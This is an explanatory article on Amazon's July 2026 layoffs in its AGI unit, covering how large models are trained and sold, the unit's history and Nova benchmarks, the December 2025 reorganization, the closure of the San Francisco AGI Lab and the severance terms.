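# Amazon's July 2026 layoffs in its artificial general intelligence unit

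## What Amazon's AGI unit does and how large AI models are built

On 22 July 2026 Amazon confirmed that it was cutting jobs in its artificial general intelligence (AGI) organization, the group that builds the company's large AI models. It did not say how many jobs. The news drew notice because Amazon's spending on AI was still rising (eWeek, *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing*, 2026).

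### What "AGI" means, at Amazon and elsewhere

AGI is a hypothetical AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. Journalists who covered the July cuts defined it differently. Millward (2026), in *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*, described a theoretical AI that understands, learns and applies knowledge just as a human does. TechNews' *亞馬遜再度裁員，通用人工智慧部門縮編* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the system must surpass human intelligence and also learn, grow and operate by itself. The difference matters little for understanding Amazon's unit. GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, observed in July 2026 that the group, despite its name, has always focused more on frontier models than on what the industry considers AGI.

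A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so it can lose that status when better ones appear. On a software engineering test that Amazon (2026) built for its own use, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 55.3 out of 100, and its newer GPT-6 Astra scored 80.8. A company that wants to stay at the frontier therefore has to keep paying for new models.

The unit's own documents fit GeekWire's description. On its recruitment page, Amazon offers applicants work on frontier models or on the capabilities that let AI agents act in the digital and physical worlds. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Amazon's technical report on Nova 2, a family of four models from late 2025, lists "Amazon Artificial General Intelligence" as its author. The report is about products for businesses. It recommends the cheapest text model for customer service chatbots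 and document processing, and compares price and speed with those of rival models.

### How a large model is made

Suppose a retailer wants a model to answer refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The model has to understand the message, find the order, apply the retailer's policy, and either issue the refund or explain why not. Little of the work of building such a model is specific to the retailer's products, and most of it is done before the retailer gets involved.

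To build a large AI model, developers and data workers first collect text, images and audio, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest to a standard format. Amazon described its methods in answers to a questionnaire, which appear with scores in the *Amazon Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). For its Nova models, Amazon crawled the web, licensed material, generated some data with other models, and had people write and annotate more. The data covers over 200 languages.

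Labelling, unlike collecting, adds information that the raw text lacks. For instance, people mark which of two replies to an angry customer is better. Amazon writes guidelines to train these labellers. Collecting, curating and labelling data can all take a lot of labour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts.

The next stage, pre-training, depends mostly on computing power. A model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. For example, if the text "the kettle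 arrived cracked and I want a" continues with "refund", and the network gave that word a probability of 0.02, the error is about 3.9. If the probability rises to 0.5, the error falls to about 0.7.

The program repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Amazon trained the Nova models on its own Trainium1 chips and two types of Nvidia chip.

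This training produces a base model. It has learned grammar, facts and how customer complaints usually read, but it would be bad at answering them. Given the message about the kettle, it might well continue with a second complaint instead of a reply, because complaints often follow one another on the web pages it trained on.

Post-training turns the base model into one that follows instructions, reasons and uses tools. For Nova Premier, an earlier flagship model, Amazon started with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on requests paired with good responses and learns to produce similar responses. One pair might be the kettle message and a polite reply that asks for the order number.

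Amazon then trained a separate reward model on human preferences. Raters compare two replies, A and B, and pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the scores of A and B. The formula gives 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A's score is two points higher.

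The next step is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization gradually adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Amazon also used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the model directly on the raters' choices, without a reward model.

Human preference is not always a good guide, though. A rater may like a warm reply that promises a refund the shop's policy forbids. Where a program can check the result, developers can have the program assign the reward instead, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They use it mainly for mathematics and code, but it could also apply to refunds, where the program could check whether the right customer received the right amount.

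The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates post-training as moderately demanding in computing power and highly demanding in labour, although data written by other models has started to reduce the labour needed. Up to January 2025, most gains in capability came from larger models and more computing power in pre-training. Over the next year, they came increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used.

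Developers alternate between post-training and evaluation until the results are good enough. One test in Amazon's Nova 2 report, the retail part of a benchmark called τ2-bench, resembles the refund case. The model has to help a customer with an order by using software tools while following the shop's rules. Nova 2 Pro, the strongest text model of the family, completed 77.7% of the retail tasks, averaged over three runs, which was about the same as leading rivals of the time (GPT-5 reached 78.3%). A failure rate of more than a fifth is high for a system with access to a shop's payments.

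For Nova 2, human raters compared images and voices from Amazon's models with those from competitors. In the image test, the raters did not know which model had made which image. Specialists inside and outside the company also tried to provoke harmful output, a practice called red teaming. Amazon has also tested models on tasks whose data it keeps out of training, so that a model cannot do well by having seen the answers. Even careful testing before release does not reliably predict how useful a model will be in practice. For example, a model can pass the retail benchmark and still fail to help a customer who wants to return part of a gift set.

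The retailer comes in only at this point. Model customization means adapting a finished model to one customer's data or task, and it mostly reuses the methods of the earlier stages. AWS's *Training for Amazon Nova models* lists continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement fine-tuning. The retailer could continue pre-training the model on its catalogue and manuals, then fine-tune it on conversations that its best staff handled, then reward it for decisions that match the refund policy. Customization therefore calls for similar skills to post-training, but it improves the model for one buyer rather than for all of them.

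Amazon argues that customers who want more than a light adaptation of a model have had only bad options. They can adapt a closed model superficially. They can keep training a downloadable model without its original data, which risks making it worse at basic things such as following instructions. Or they can build a model from scratch at enormous expense. Amazon's alternative, a service called Nova Forge, gives customers copies of Nova from several points in its training and lets them mix their own data with Amazon's. It costs $100,000 a year, according to *Amazon Steps Forward*, and eCommerceNews names Booking.com, Reddit and Sony among the users.

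Amazon had a product to sell when it listed those bad options, and it left out the cheapest alternative. A retailer can include its refund policy in the instructions sent to the model with every message, or let the model look the policy up. That may well be enough for a shop with ordinary rules.

The last stage is serving, which means running the model for real customers. Engineers first connect it to other software, such as the order database, the payment system and perhaps a filter that blocks harmful messages. These connections make the model an agent that can find the order, check the date and send the money with much less help from staff, instead of only drafting a reply to the kettle's owner. The agent can also send money it shouldn't, and staff may not notice until the money has gone.

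From then on, every reply uses computing power. Models that write out reasoning steps before they answer use more of it, and Nova 2 customers can set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high. A simple refund probably needs little reasoning, while a dispute over three partial deliveries may need more.

The July cuts fell unevenly. Employees in model customization, post-training, and parts of the AGI data services and information teams said in posts on LinkedIn and online forums that the cuts had affected them, according to eWeek, which cited CNBC and Reuters. Those are mostly the stages that need many people, and the list does not include pre-training, which mostly needs chips.

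That pattern is suggestive, but the evidence for it is thin. Amazon did not identify every team, and people who post about losing their jobs are not a representative sample. Outsiders also cannot work out what share of the staff at each stage was laid off, because Amazon did not tell Stanford CRFM how it organizes the teams behind Nova or how it divides computing power among them.

### How AWS earns money from models

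Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud computing business, and it sells access to AI models through a service called Bedrock. The retailer's software sends the customer's message to Bedrock, a model there produces the reply, and AWS charges for the input and output tokens.

Each conversation with a model brings in very little money. Ergo, the model Amazon released in December 2026, costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to Faisal (2026), *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*. If a refund conversation takes 3,000 tokens of input (the policy, the order, and the customer's message) and 500 of output, it costs $0.0045. A million such conversations would bring AWS $4,500. The business therefore depends on volume, which agents increase because a task with many steps uses far more tokens than a single answer.

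Amazon keeps the whole payment when a customer uses one of its own models, but it has also paid the full cost of building that model. Bedrock also sells other companies' models, and AWS collects the customer's payment for these and keeps a share. The best known is Claude, from the AI developer Anthropic, which AWS offers to business customers, as Fortune (2026) reported.

In September 2026, Reuters obtained Anthropic's draft filing for its stock market listing, and 龙 summarised the figures in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Sales through the clouds of Amazon and Google came to about $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47% of Anthropic's revenue. Reuters estimated that the two companies together kept about $351 million of this, roughly 16 cents of each dollar. The estimate does not make clear how much of that went to Amazon. Anthropic counts the full amount that customers pay as its own revenue and books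 the cloud companies' part as a cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

AWS also earns money as Anthropic's supplier. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The 2025 fees on Claude sales look small beside that commitment. AWS can therefore make a great deal of money from AI even when its customers prefer another company's model, and Amazon's managers have to weigh the cost of their own models against this income.

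A model has open weights when anyone can download the numbers it learned in training, run it on their own machines and adapt it. Nova Premier's weights are closed, so customers have to reach it through Amazon. Ergo's weights are open, and Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can use it on Bedrock or download it from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Open weights give customers more control, but they also make a model harder to keep safe, because its developer cannot recall it after release and users can more easily remove its safeguards. They also change what Amazon can charge for. A retailer that runs Ergo on its own hardware pays AWS no fee per token, but a retailer without the hardware has to rent it, and AWS is one of the companies that rents it out.

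## The AGI unit from its founding to June 2026

### Founding under Rohit Prasad

Amazon set up the AGI organization in the summer of 2023. It was already renting out other companies' models, and teams around the company had separately built several smaller ones. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, wanted one team to build much larger models. *Amazon Puts Alexa Leader Rohit Prasad in Charge of Generative AI Program* (2023) quotes a leaked email in which he told staff, "We are going to pool some resources centrally."

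Jassy put Rohit Prasad in charge and supervised him directly. Prasad had been head scientist of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and had run all of Alexa since November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Amazon was rushing to get a competitive language model that could also revive Alexa, as Goldman reported in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025). Former Alexa executives held almost all the new unit's senior posts.

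By November 2023 the unit was training a model codenamed Olympus. *Amazon dedicates team to train ambitious AI model codenamed 'Olympus'* (Hu, 2023) cited two anonymous sources who said the model had 2 trillion parameters, or weights. OpenAI's GPT-4, then one of the best models available, reportedly had 1 trillion. At two bytes per weight, 2 trillion weights fill four terabytes of memory, so engineers have to spread such a model over many chips to train and run it. Amazon dropped the name before it released anything.

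Hu's sources also said that companies using AWS want top-performing models, and that Amazon believed its own models would make AWS more attractive to them. But AWS customers could already use Anthropic's models, so Amazon's would attract them only if they were about as good or much cheaper. For the next two years, Amazon competed mostly on price.

The unit also ran the models behind Alexa, in addition to those for AWS customers, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025). Amazon had announced a more conversational Alexa in September 2023, but Fortune (2024) found that it still hadn't come out by December 2024. Goldman recalls interviews in which employees who had worked on Alexa blamed its problems partly on a lack of adequate data. Amazon had wanted to build a competitive model partly to revive Alexa, but when the new assistant came out,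 Anthropic's Claude answered some of its queries.

### The Adept and Covariant deals

In 2024 Amazon brought in outside researchers through two deals of a kind reporters call a "reverse acquihire". In each, Amazon hired a startup's founders and some of their colleagues and paid to license its technology, but left the startup as a separate company. In an ordinary acquihire, the large company buys the startup, mainly to get its staff.

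Amazon began by hiring cofounders of Adept, a San Francisco startup, in June 2024. Adept built agents for office work such as extracting information from documents, sending emails and processing applications. Its chief executive, David Luan, was vice president of engineering at OpenAI before co-founding Adept in 2022. The company had raised more than $410 million and was valued at more than $1 billion, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024).

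Amazon hired Luan, four other Adept co-founders and several of their colleagues. It also licensed Adept's agent technology, models and a few datasets. GeekWire reported that Amazon said about 20 people would stay at Adept, which had around 100 employees according to LinkedIn. Luan joined the AGI organization under Prasad, who gave him a team called AGI Autonomy and added to it an existing Amazon group that worked on automation.

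Adept said that building general-purpose models as well as a product would have meant spending much of its attention on raising money. It had already raised $410 million, and its need for more helps explain why it would let its founders go to a company with its own data centers. It is less clear what Amazon gained by not buying Adept outright. In March 2024, Microsoft had hired much of the leadership and staff of another startup, Inflection AI, and agreed to pay a license fee of roughly $650 million. By June, GeekWire noted, the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether Microsoft had structured that deal to gain control of Inflection without a merger review. Amazon's deal was structured similarly. A non-exclusive license leaves the startup free to sell its technology to others, but a company that has lost its founders is a much weaker competitor.

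Two months later Amazon made a similar agreement with Covariant, whose models help warehouse robots see, reason and act. Amazon again took a non-exclusive license. It hired three founders, Pieter Abbeel, Peter Chen and Rocky Duan, all former OpenAI researchers, GeekWire reported. About a quarter of Covariant's staff also joined Amazon, while Covariant continued to serve its dozens of customers. Amazon said the new hires joined the robotics team that serves its warehouses, not the AGI organization. Abbeel would later run the company's most important model team.

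### The AGI Lab and Nova Act

In December 2024, Luan and Abbeel announced a new research team in San Francisco. Amazon named it the AGI SF Lab, or AGI Lab for short. Luan led it and the people from Adept formed its core, while Abbeel kept his robotics post and worked closely with Luan, according to The Robot Report.

In Amazon's announcement, Luan and Abbeel wrote that they wanted the lab to build useful agents that could act in the real world, learn from human feedback, correct themselves midway through a task and infer what a person wanted. Their main bets included combining language models with reinforcement learning to improve reasoning and planning, and having the system learn a "world model", an internal simulation that predicts what will happen after an action.

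Luan and Abbeel planned to hire only a few dozen people, some from physics, mathematics or quantitative finance. A small team gives each researcher more computing power. A thousand chips would give 50 people 20 each, while 500 people would get only two each, too few for many experiments. They also promised long-term support for risky research. Amazon closed the lab about 19 months later.

Its best-known product was Nova Act, a web browser agent that Amazon introduced in March 2025. Developers describe a task in ordinary language, adding Python code if they wish, and the agent clicks, types and reads pages as a person would. This is useful for websites that other programs cannot connect to. If the retailer from the refund example handled returns through a supplier's old website of this kind, Nova Act could log in and fill out the return form.

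Such an agent has to be very reliable at each step, because errors accumulate. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake spoils it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish only 36% of its tasks. To finish 90%, it must get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

In December 2025, Amazon made Nova Act a full AWS service and reported 90% reliability on early customers' tasks. It had trained a special version of one of its models by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks in hundreds of simulated web environments. Amazon said that the startup Sola Systems used the service for hundreds of thousands of workflows a month and that the car rental company Hertz used it to test its booking platform. Amazon had picked these customers to advertise the product. Even at 90% reliability, hundreds of thousands of workflows a month would produce tens of thousands of failures, so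 a company would need a way to catch them.

### The first Nova models

A week before the lab's announcement, Amazon had introduced the Nova family of models, the AGI organization's first big release. Nova Micro handled only text and was the fastest and cheapest. Nova Lite could also read images, documents and video at low cost, and Nova Pro did the same more accurately. For advertising and entertainment, Nova Canvas produced images and Nova Reel produced six-second video clips.

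In its technical report on these models, Amazon (2025) compared Nova Pro with the leading models of late 2024. All of them are now long out of date. The first four rows give scores out of 100.

| Test, late 2024 | Nova Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.9 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 85.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 46.9 | 58.0 | 48.4 | 55.1 |
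| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 76.6 | 78.3 | 76.6 | 86.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 92.1 | 90.2 | 89.8 | 91.7 |
| Speed (tokens per second) | 100 | 57 | 163 | 58 |

Some of these differences could be due to chance. Amazon estimated the margin of error with a standard formula, 1.96 × √(S(1−S)/N), where S is the share of correct answers and N is the number of questions. On the science test, the margin is 4.6 points either way for both Nova Pro and GPT-4o. The margin for the difference between two such scores is √(4.6² + 4.6²), or about 6.5 points. Chance could therefore explain GPT-4o's lead of 1.5 points, but Claude's lead of 11.1 points is too large for that. Nova Pro's lead in following instructions was also small enough to be due to chance.

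Nova Pro was thus roughly level with GPT-4o and behind Claude and Gemini on some of the harder material. Its advantage was price. Amazon (2024) said that its text models cost at least 75% less than the best performers of comparable intelligence, and The Decoder, a German AI news site, agreed that Nova Pro was significantly cheaper than Claude models with similar scores. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, lists Nova Pro at $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens. Nova Micro cost $0.035 and $0.14. At these prices, a shop handling a million simple refund conversations a month, each with 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, would have paid $4,000 for Nova Pro or $175 for Nova Micro.

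The flagship, Nova Premier, wasn't ready at the launch. Amazon planned it for early 2025, as *Competitive Performance, Competitive Prices* noted at the time, and released it on 30 April. It was meant for long documents, large codebases and multi-step tasks. Amazon had also promised that in early 2025 its models would accept more than two million tokens of input. Premier accepted one million, according to Amazon's technical report (2025), and the next generation accepted no more than that.

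Developers could also use Premier to train smaller models through distillation. A developer collects requests from real use, has the large model answer them, and trains a small model to give similar answers. The retailer could use Premier to write 50,000 replies to customers and then train Nova Micro on them. The small model would still be weak on most subjects, but it could handle refunds nearly as well as Premier and cost far less to run.

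Premier was a disappointment as a frontier model. It scored 87.4% on the general knowledge test, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier, our most capable model for complex tasks* (2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had both scored higher in the table Amazon published months earlier, though the test conditions may have differed. By Amazon's count, Premier equalled or beat comparable models on only about half of the benchmarks. Neowin's *Amazon unveils Nova Premier, its most advanced yet underwhelming model* noted that the comparison left out the latest models from OpenAI and Google, and judged that those companies offered better models for less money. If so, Amazon had briefly lost its price advantage too.

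Amazon had compared Premier only with models that do not reason at length before answering, even though its rivals were by then also selling models that do. Premier scored 17.3% on AIME 2025, a set of math competition problems.

### Nova 2

Amazon closed much of that gap in December 2025, when it presented Nova 2 at re:Invent, the yearly AWS conference. Nova 2 Lite was for everyday work such as customer service, and Nova 2 Pro was for difficult tasks such as writing software and long-range planning. Both could reason step by step. Nova 2 Sonic held spoken conversations and could book a flight in the background while the customer kept talking. Nova 2 Omni accepted text, images, video and speech, and produced text and images, so a marketing team could make a whole campaign with one model.

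Amazon also launched Nova Forge, which lets customers mix their own data into Nova's training. Forge customers got early access to Nova 2 Pro and Omni. They could also train a model in their own simulated work environments, which Amazon calls gyms.

Amazon's technical report on Nova 2 compares the models with those that rivals were selling in late 2025. These scores, too, are history.

| Test, December 2025 | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
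|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 56.9 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 17.3 | 92.3 | 87.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 36.2 | 80.2 | 57.3 | 72.9 | 70.4 |
| Telecom support with tools (τ²-bench) | 38.3 | 92.7 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 87.1 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.4 | 61.5 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 76.2 |
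| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 1.0) | 11.3 | 41.3 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 56.3 |

The improvement over Premier in seven months was very large, and Nova 2 Pro led its rivals in following instructions and in telecom support. Independent testing supports Amazon's results in both areas. *Amazon Steps Forward* reported that Artificial Analysis measured a preview version at 79% in following instructions and 93% in telecom support, and the telecom score tied for first place.

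In coding, however, Nova 2 Pro was about 15 points behind all three rivals on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems taken from real projects. Amazon gave a score of 70.0% in the report's introduction, which it reached by using extra computing power during the test and its own supporting software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82.0% when Anthropic also gave it extra computing power. Weakness in coding was costly for a cloud company that charges by the token, because coding agents use so many tokens.

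In its announcement, Amazon reported that Nova 2 Pro was "equal or better" on 10 of 16 benchmarks against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8 of 16 against GPT-5.1, and 8 of 18 against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Such counts depend on which tests a company chooses and do not show the size of each lead. Nova 2 Lite did better against the cheaper models in its class, matching or beating Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on 13 of 15 tests and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini on 11 of 17.

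The image results were also mixed. An outside company ran a blind comparison using 1,000 descriptions. A win counted as one and a tie as a half, so a score of 50% would mean that two models were equally good. Omni scored 85.8% against Nova Canvas, Amazon's earlier image model, but trailed OpenAI's GPT Image-1 (42.3%) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (39.2%).

Prices had also risen. Nova 2 Lite cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, while the original Nova Lite had cost $0.06 and $0.24. The refund conversation would have cost about $0.002 instead of $0.0003, roughly seven times as much, before counting any reasoning tokens. Nova 2 Pro, at $1.25 and $10, cost more than twice as much as Nova Pro for the same conversation. Customers did get far better models for the higher price. Amazon calculated that Nova 2 Lite cost a seventh as much as Premier and outperformed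 it on multi-step problems. But a shop with simple needs that had chosen Nova for its low price had less reason to upgrade.

### The reorganization of December 2025

On 17 December 2025, Jassy told employees that Prasad would leave at the end of the year. He presented this as Prasad's own decision and credited him with twelve models that tens of thousands of companies were using. Goldman wrote that the news was somewhat surprising because Prasad had been at re:Invent two weeks earlier to talk about Nova 2. Goldman also noted that journalists had for two years been describing Amazon's AI work as behind its competitors'.

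In the same memo, which Amazon published, Jassy merged three groups under Peter DeSantis: the AGI organization, Amazon's chip design teams, and its quantum computing research. DeSantis had been at Amazon for 27 years. He led the service that rents out computers by the hour when it launched in 2006, and later ran the data centers and led the purchase of Annapurna Labs, which became Amazon's chip design team. His experience was mostly in infrastructure, whereas Prasad's was in language and speech. The merger also moved the AGI organization down a level, since Prasad had reported to Jassy as head of that unit alone and DeSantis had to divide his attention among all three.

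In the memo, Jassy put Abbeel in charge of the Frontier Model Research (FMR) team, which builds the base model. Abbeel would also continue his work on robots. DeSantis was to announce the rest of the structure, including who would lead post-training and model customization, two areas where employees later reported job cuts.

Jassy's main stated reason for the merger was "the advantages of optimizing across models, chips, and cloud software and infrastructure". DeSantis expanded on this at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, on 17 June 2026. He argued that if chip designers do not tell model designers what is coming, nobody does the research needed to use a new chip until it is available, "and then you're waiting months and months". Amazon's account of the conversation describes the result he wanted as a flywheel, in which better chips lead to better and cheaper models, and the needs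 of those models guide the next chips.

Suppose, for example, that a future chip will calculate very quickly with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Storing a model's weights in 8 bits halves the memory they need, so the 2 trillion weights reported for Olympus would take up two terabytes instead of four. Less data then has to move between the memory and the processor, and that movement is often what slows a model down. But 8-bit numbers are less precise, and the rounding errors can add up until the model stops learning. Model designers who know about the format a year ahead can simulate it on existing chips, find out which parts of the network tolerate it and keep the rest in 16 bits. The chip designers learn from these simulations whether the format is worth building.

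The argument is sound, but Amazon did not necessarily need to build its own frontier models to get this benefit. Anthropic had already agreed to train its models on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and could tell the chip designers what a leading model requires. Still, an in-house team can share plans that an outside company would keep secret, and its managers can order it to redesign a model to suit a chip. As evidence that the flywheel was working, Amazon cited startups that build world models and were getting nearly double the industry's average computing efficiency from Trainium. That is a good sign for the chip, but it doesn't show whether Amazon's own models help it design chips, because the startups' models were not Amazon's.

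The case for joint design is also strongest for the base model, whose training depends most on chips. It is a much weaker reason for Amazon to maintain separate models for images, video and voice.

### Luan's exit and the admission of June 2026

Luan left Amazon in February 2026, and Bryan Silverthorn took over the AGI Lab, according to AI Engineer's *Agents, codebases, and teams*. Jassy had announced the reorganization two months before Luan left, but some journalists who covered the July cuts wrongly described it as a response to his exit. The reorganization may have played some part in Luan's decision to leave, since it removed Prasad, who had hired him, and gave the base models to Abbeel, but the dates alone don't show whether it did. Within about two months, the AGI organization had lost its founding head and the founding head of its San Francisco lab.

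Four months later, on the day of the Paris conference, DeSantis acknowledged that Amazon was behind. *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that he told CNBC the company's models "haven't been at the very frontier for the very largest, most demanding workloads". He hoped that Amazon would be "in the conversation about leading models in the coming year". To catch up, it would rely on its own chips, its proprietary data and the size of its cloud.

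Amazon had promised "frontier intelligence" in the opening lines of its technical report on the first Nova models. DeSantis's more qualified description fits the benchmarks better. Nova 2 had done well at following instructions and handling customer support but had trailed in software, which is among the most demanding work that companies give to models.

At the conference, DeSantis said AI needed "a couple more orders of magnitude" of improvement before it became truly interesting, and that future systems would need new designs beyond the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. For example, an AI that converses as people do would have to react within about 40 milliseconds. If he is right, a company that is behind with the present type of model could still lead with the next one. That view also suits an executive whose models are behind, and it is hard to reconcile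 with a plan to catch up within a year, which would have to rely mostly on existing designs.

DeSantis named no benchmark for the goal, and a model can be "in the conversation" without coming first on any test. He gave himself a year, until about June 2027. Amazon confirmed the job cuts in his organization five weeks after he spoke.

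## The job cuts of 22 July 2026 and the closing of the San Francisco lab

### What Amazon confirmed

Amazon did not announce the cuts. On Wednesday 22 July, employees wrote on online forums that they had been affected, and Reuters asked the company about it. A spokesman replied that Amazon was "eliminating some roles within parts of our AGI organization". Bensinger (2026) published the reply that day in *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group*, the first news report of the cuts.

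Over the next day Amazon gave other outlets a longer version of the same statement. Millward of the trade magazine CRN published it, as did the Seattle television station KIRO 7 in *Amazon announces layoffs in artificial general intelligence group* (2026). In both versions Amazon called large AI models "one of the most important things we're working on" and explained the cuts as "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers". In the longer one it also promised to keep investing in the areas most important to its customers' future.

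The explanation is hard to test because Amazon did not name the initiatives and could have defended a cut to almost any team in the same words. GeekWire reported the cuts alongside a $1 billion AWS program that places engineers with businesses building agents. Amazon evidently believes customers want this program, but GeekWire made the connection between it and the cuts itself.

Amazon confirmed neither the number of jobs nor where the employees worked, as KIRO 7 noted.

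### The teams that employees named

The public information about the teams comes from the employees. Bensinger found posts by people who worked under two vice presidents: Adeeb Shanaa, in charge of AGI data services, and Vishal Sharma, in charge of AGI information. eWeek presumably got the other two areas on its list, model customization and post-training, from CNBC, because Bensinger's Reuters report does not mention them.

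Shanaa's title fits work that Amazon described to Stanford CRFM, such as writing guidelines for the people who label training data. Some of this work has to be redone for each new kind of model, because labels for refund conversations don't help in judging a video clip. A company that builds fewer kinds of model therefore needs less of it.

Sharma's title is harder to interpret. "Information" may mean the facts a model looks up when it answers, rather than the examples it trains on. A model learns nothing new after training ends, so an assistant such as Alexa needs a separate supply of today's weather, prices and football scores. This reading is a guess from the title, and the team may have done something else.

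Amazon may have needed fewer people for post-training, or may have been planning fewer models. The cuts there can't mean that it was giving up post-training, since every usable model needs it.

The cuts in model customization are the hardest to reconcile with Amazon's statement. Customization is the part of the work closest to customers, and Amazon had launched Nova Forge to sell more of it only seven months earlier. Perhaps Amazon expected the AWS engineers in the $1 billion program to do more of this work. That would fit the statement, but there is no evidence that any jobs moved from one group to the other. It is also possible that only a few people in customization lost their jobs, since it is hard to tell from a LinkedIn post how many people a team has lost.

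### The closing of the lab

Later that week The Information, a technology news site, reported that Amazon had closed the AGI Lab, the San Francisco team that worked on agents. An Amazon spokesperson then confirmed to GeekWire that the company was closing its San Francisco AGI site as part of the same layoffs.

According to The Information, whose figures GeekWire repeated, the lab's team grew to about 80 people at its peak. More than a dozen of the people who had come from the startup Adept later left, including Luan, the lab's first head. GeekWire put the original Adept group at several dozen. If that means about 40, roughly a third had left before Amazon closed the lab.

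Amazon had made the Adept deal largely to get the people, and many of them had already left. The lab may have been breaking up before Amazon closed it. People may also have left because they could see that the lab had lost support after the reorganization of December 2025. The available dates fit both accounts.

The lab's long-term research also fit poorly with the reason Amazon gave for the cuts. Some of it could have become very valuable, but in July 2026 a researcher building a world model for robots would have struggled to name an AWS customer waiting for it.

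Some journalists thought the closing signaled a much larger change. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* described the lab as a team set up to pursue human-level AI, and concluded that Amazon had stopped trying to build the smartest models itself. The same article also said the lab's job was to make agents more useful to businesses, which is a better description of what it did. The names encouraged the mistake, because shutting an "AGI Lab" sounds like giving up on AGI, but Amazon had never used the term very seriously. In his December 2025 memo, which Amazon published, Jassy put the name in quotation marks, writing of "the team we've called 'AGI'".

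Abbeel's Frontier Model Research (FMR) team, not the lab, built Amazon's base models. The lab studied what agents could do with a model, and Amazon described this research in a job listing as building on the work of the wider AGI organization. Amazon had closed the lab by the end of the week, but it kept the FMR team and told GeekWire that the team's research would continue.

GeekWire reported that Nova Act, the lab's browser agent, was also still available on AWS and used by customers. AWS was adding to its other products for agents, including Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, and Kiro, a tool for writing software.

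But keeping a service available takes much less work than improving it. Websites often change their layouts, and an agent that clicks through them has to adapt. Raising Nova Act's reliability above the 90% that Amazon had reported is partly a research problem, and Amazon had just closed the site where the researchers worked. Some of them may have continued this work from another office. If they did not, customers would probably notice slowly, as the agent failed more often on sites that had changed.

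### Terms for the employees

Amazon offered US employees 90 days of pay and benefits, help finding a new job, transitional health benefits, and eligibility for a severance payment. An employee notified on 22 July would have stayed on the payroll until about 20 October. Quartz (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon had given the affected workers the same terms. The spokesperson did not give the severance amount or the terms for employees in other countries.

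The spokesperson who confirmed the San Francisco closing to GeekWire said employees could also look for other jobs at Amazon, with the company's support. Amazon had made a similar offer in its much larger round of cuts in January, when it gave most US employees 90 days to look for a new role inside the company (Amazon, 2026). Such an offer is less useful to a specialist in training agents by reinforcement learning than to a software engineer, who can work in hundreds of Amazon teams. The specialist has far fewer to choose from, especially just after the company has closed the lab that did this training.

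The 90 days are also less generous than they look for at least some of the staff, because US law requires 60 days' notice of certain layoffs. Employees keep their jobs during that time and should go on receiving their regular pay and benefits, according to California WARN, a website that tracks the state's layoffs. Amazon was therefore adding 30 days to what it already owed the employees covered by the law, and chose to give all 90 days to anyone who was not covered.

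### How many jobs

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires this notice. Employers with at least 100 full-time employees must notify workers and the state government 60 days before a mass layoff or site closing. States publish the notices, so they often reveal numbers that a company would rather keep private. Amazon has usually filed them. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Amazon Lays Off Thousands Amid Boosts in AI Investments*, the company seemed careful to follow the act's broad requirements in its cuts of late 2025.

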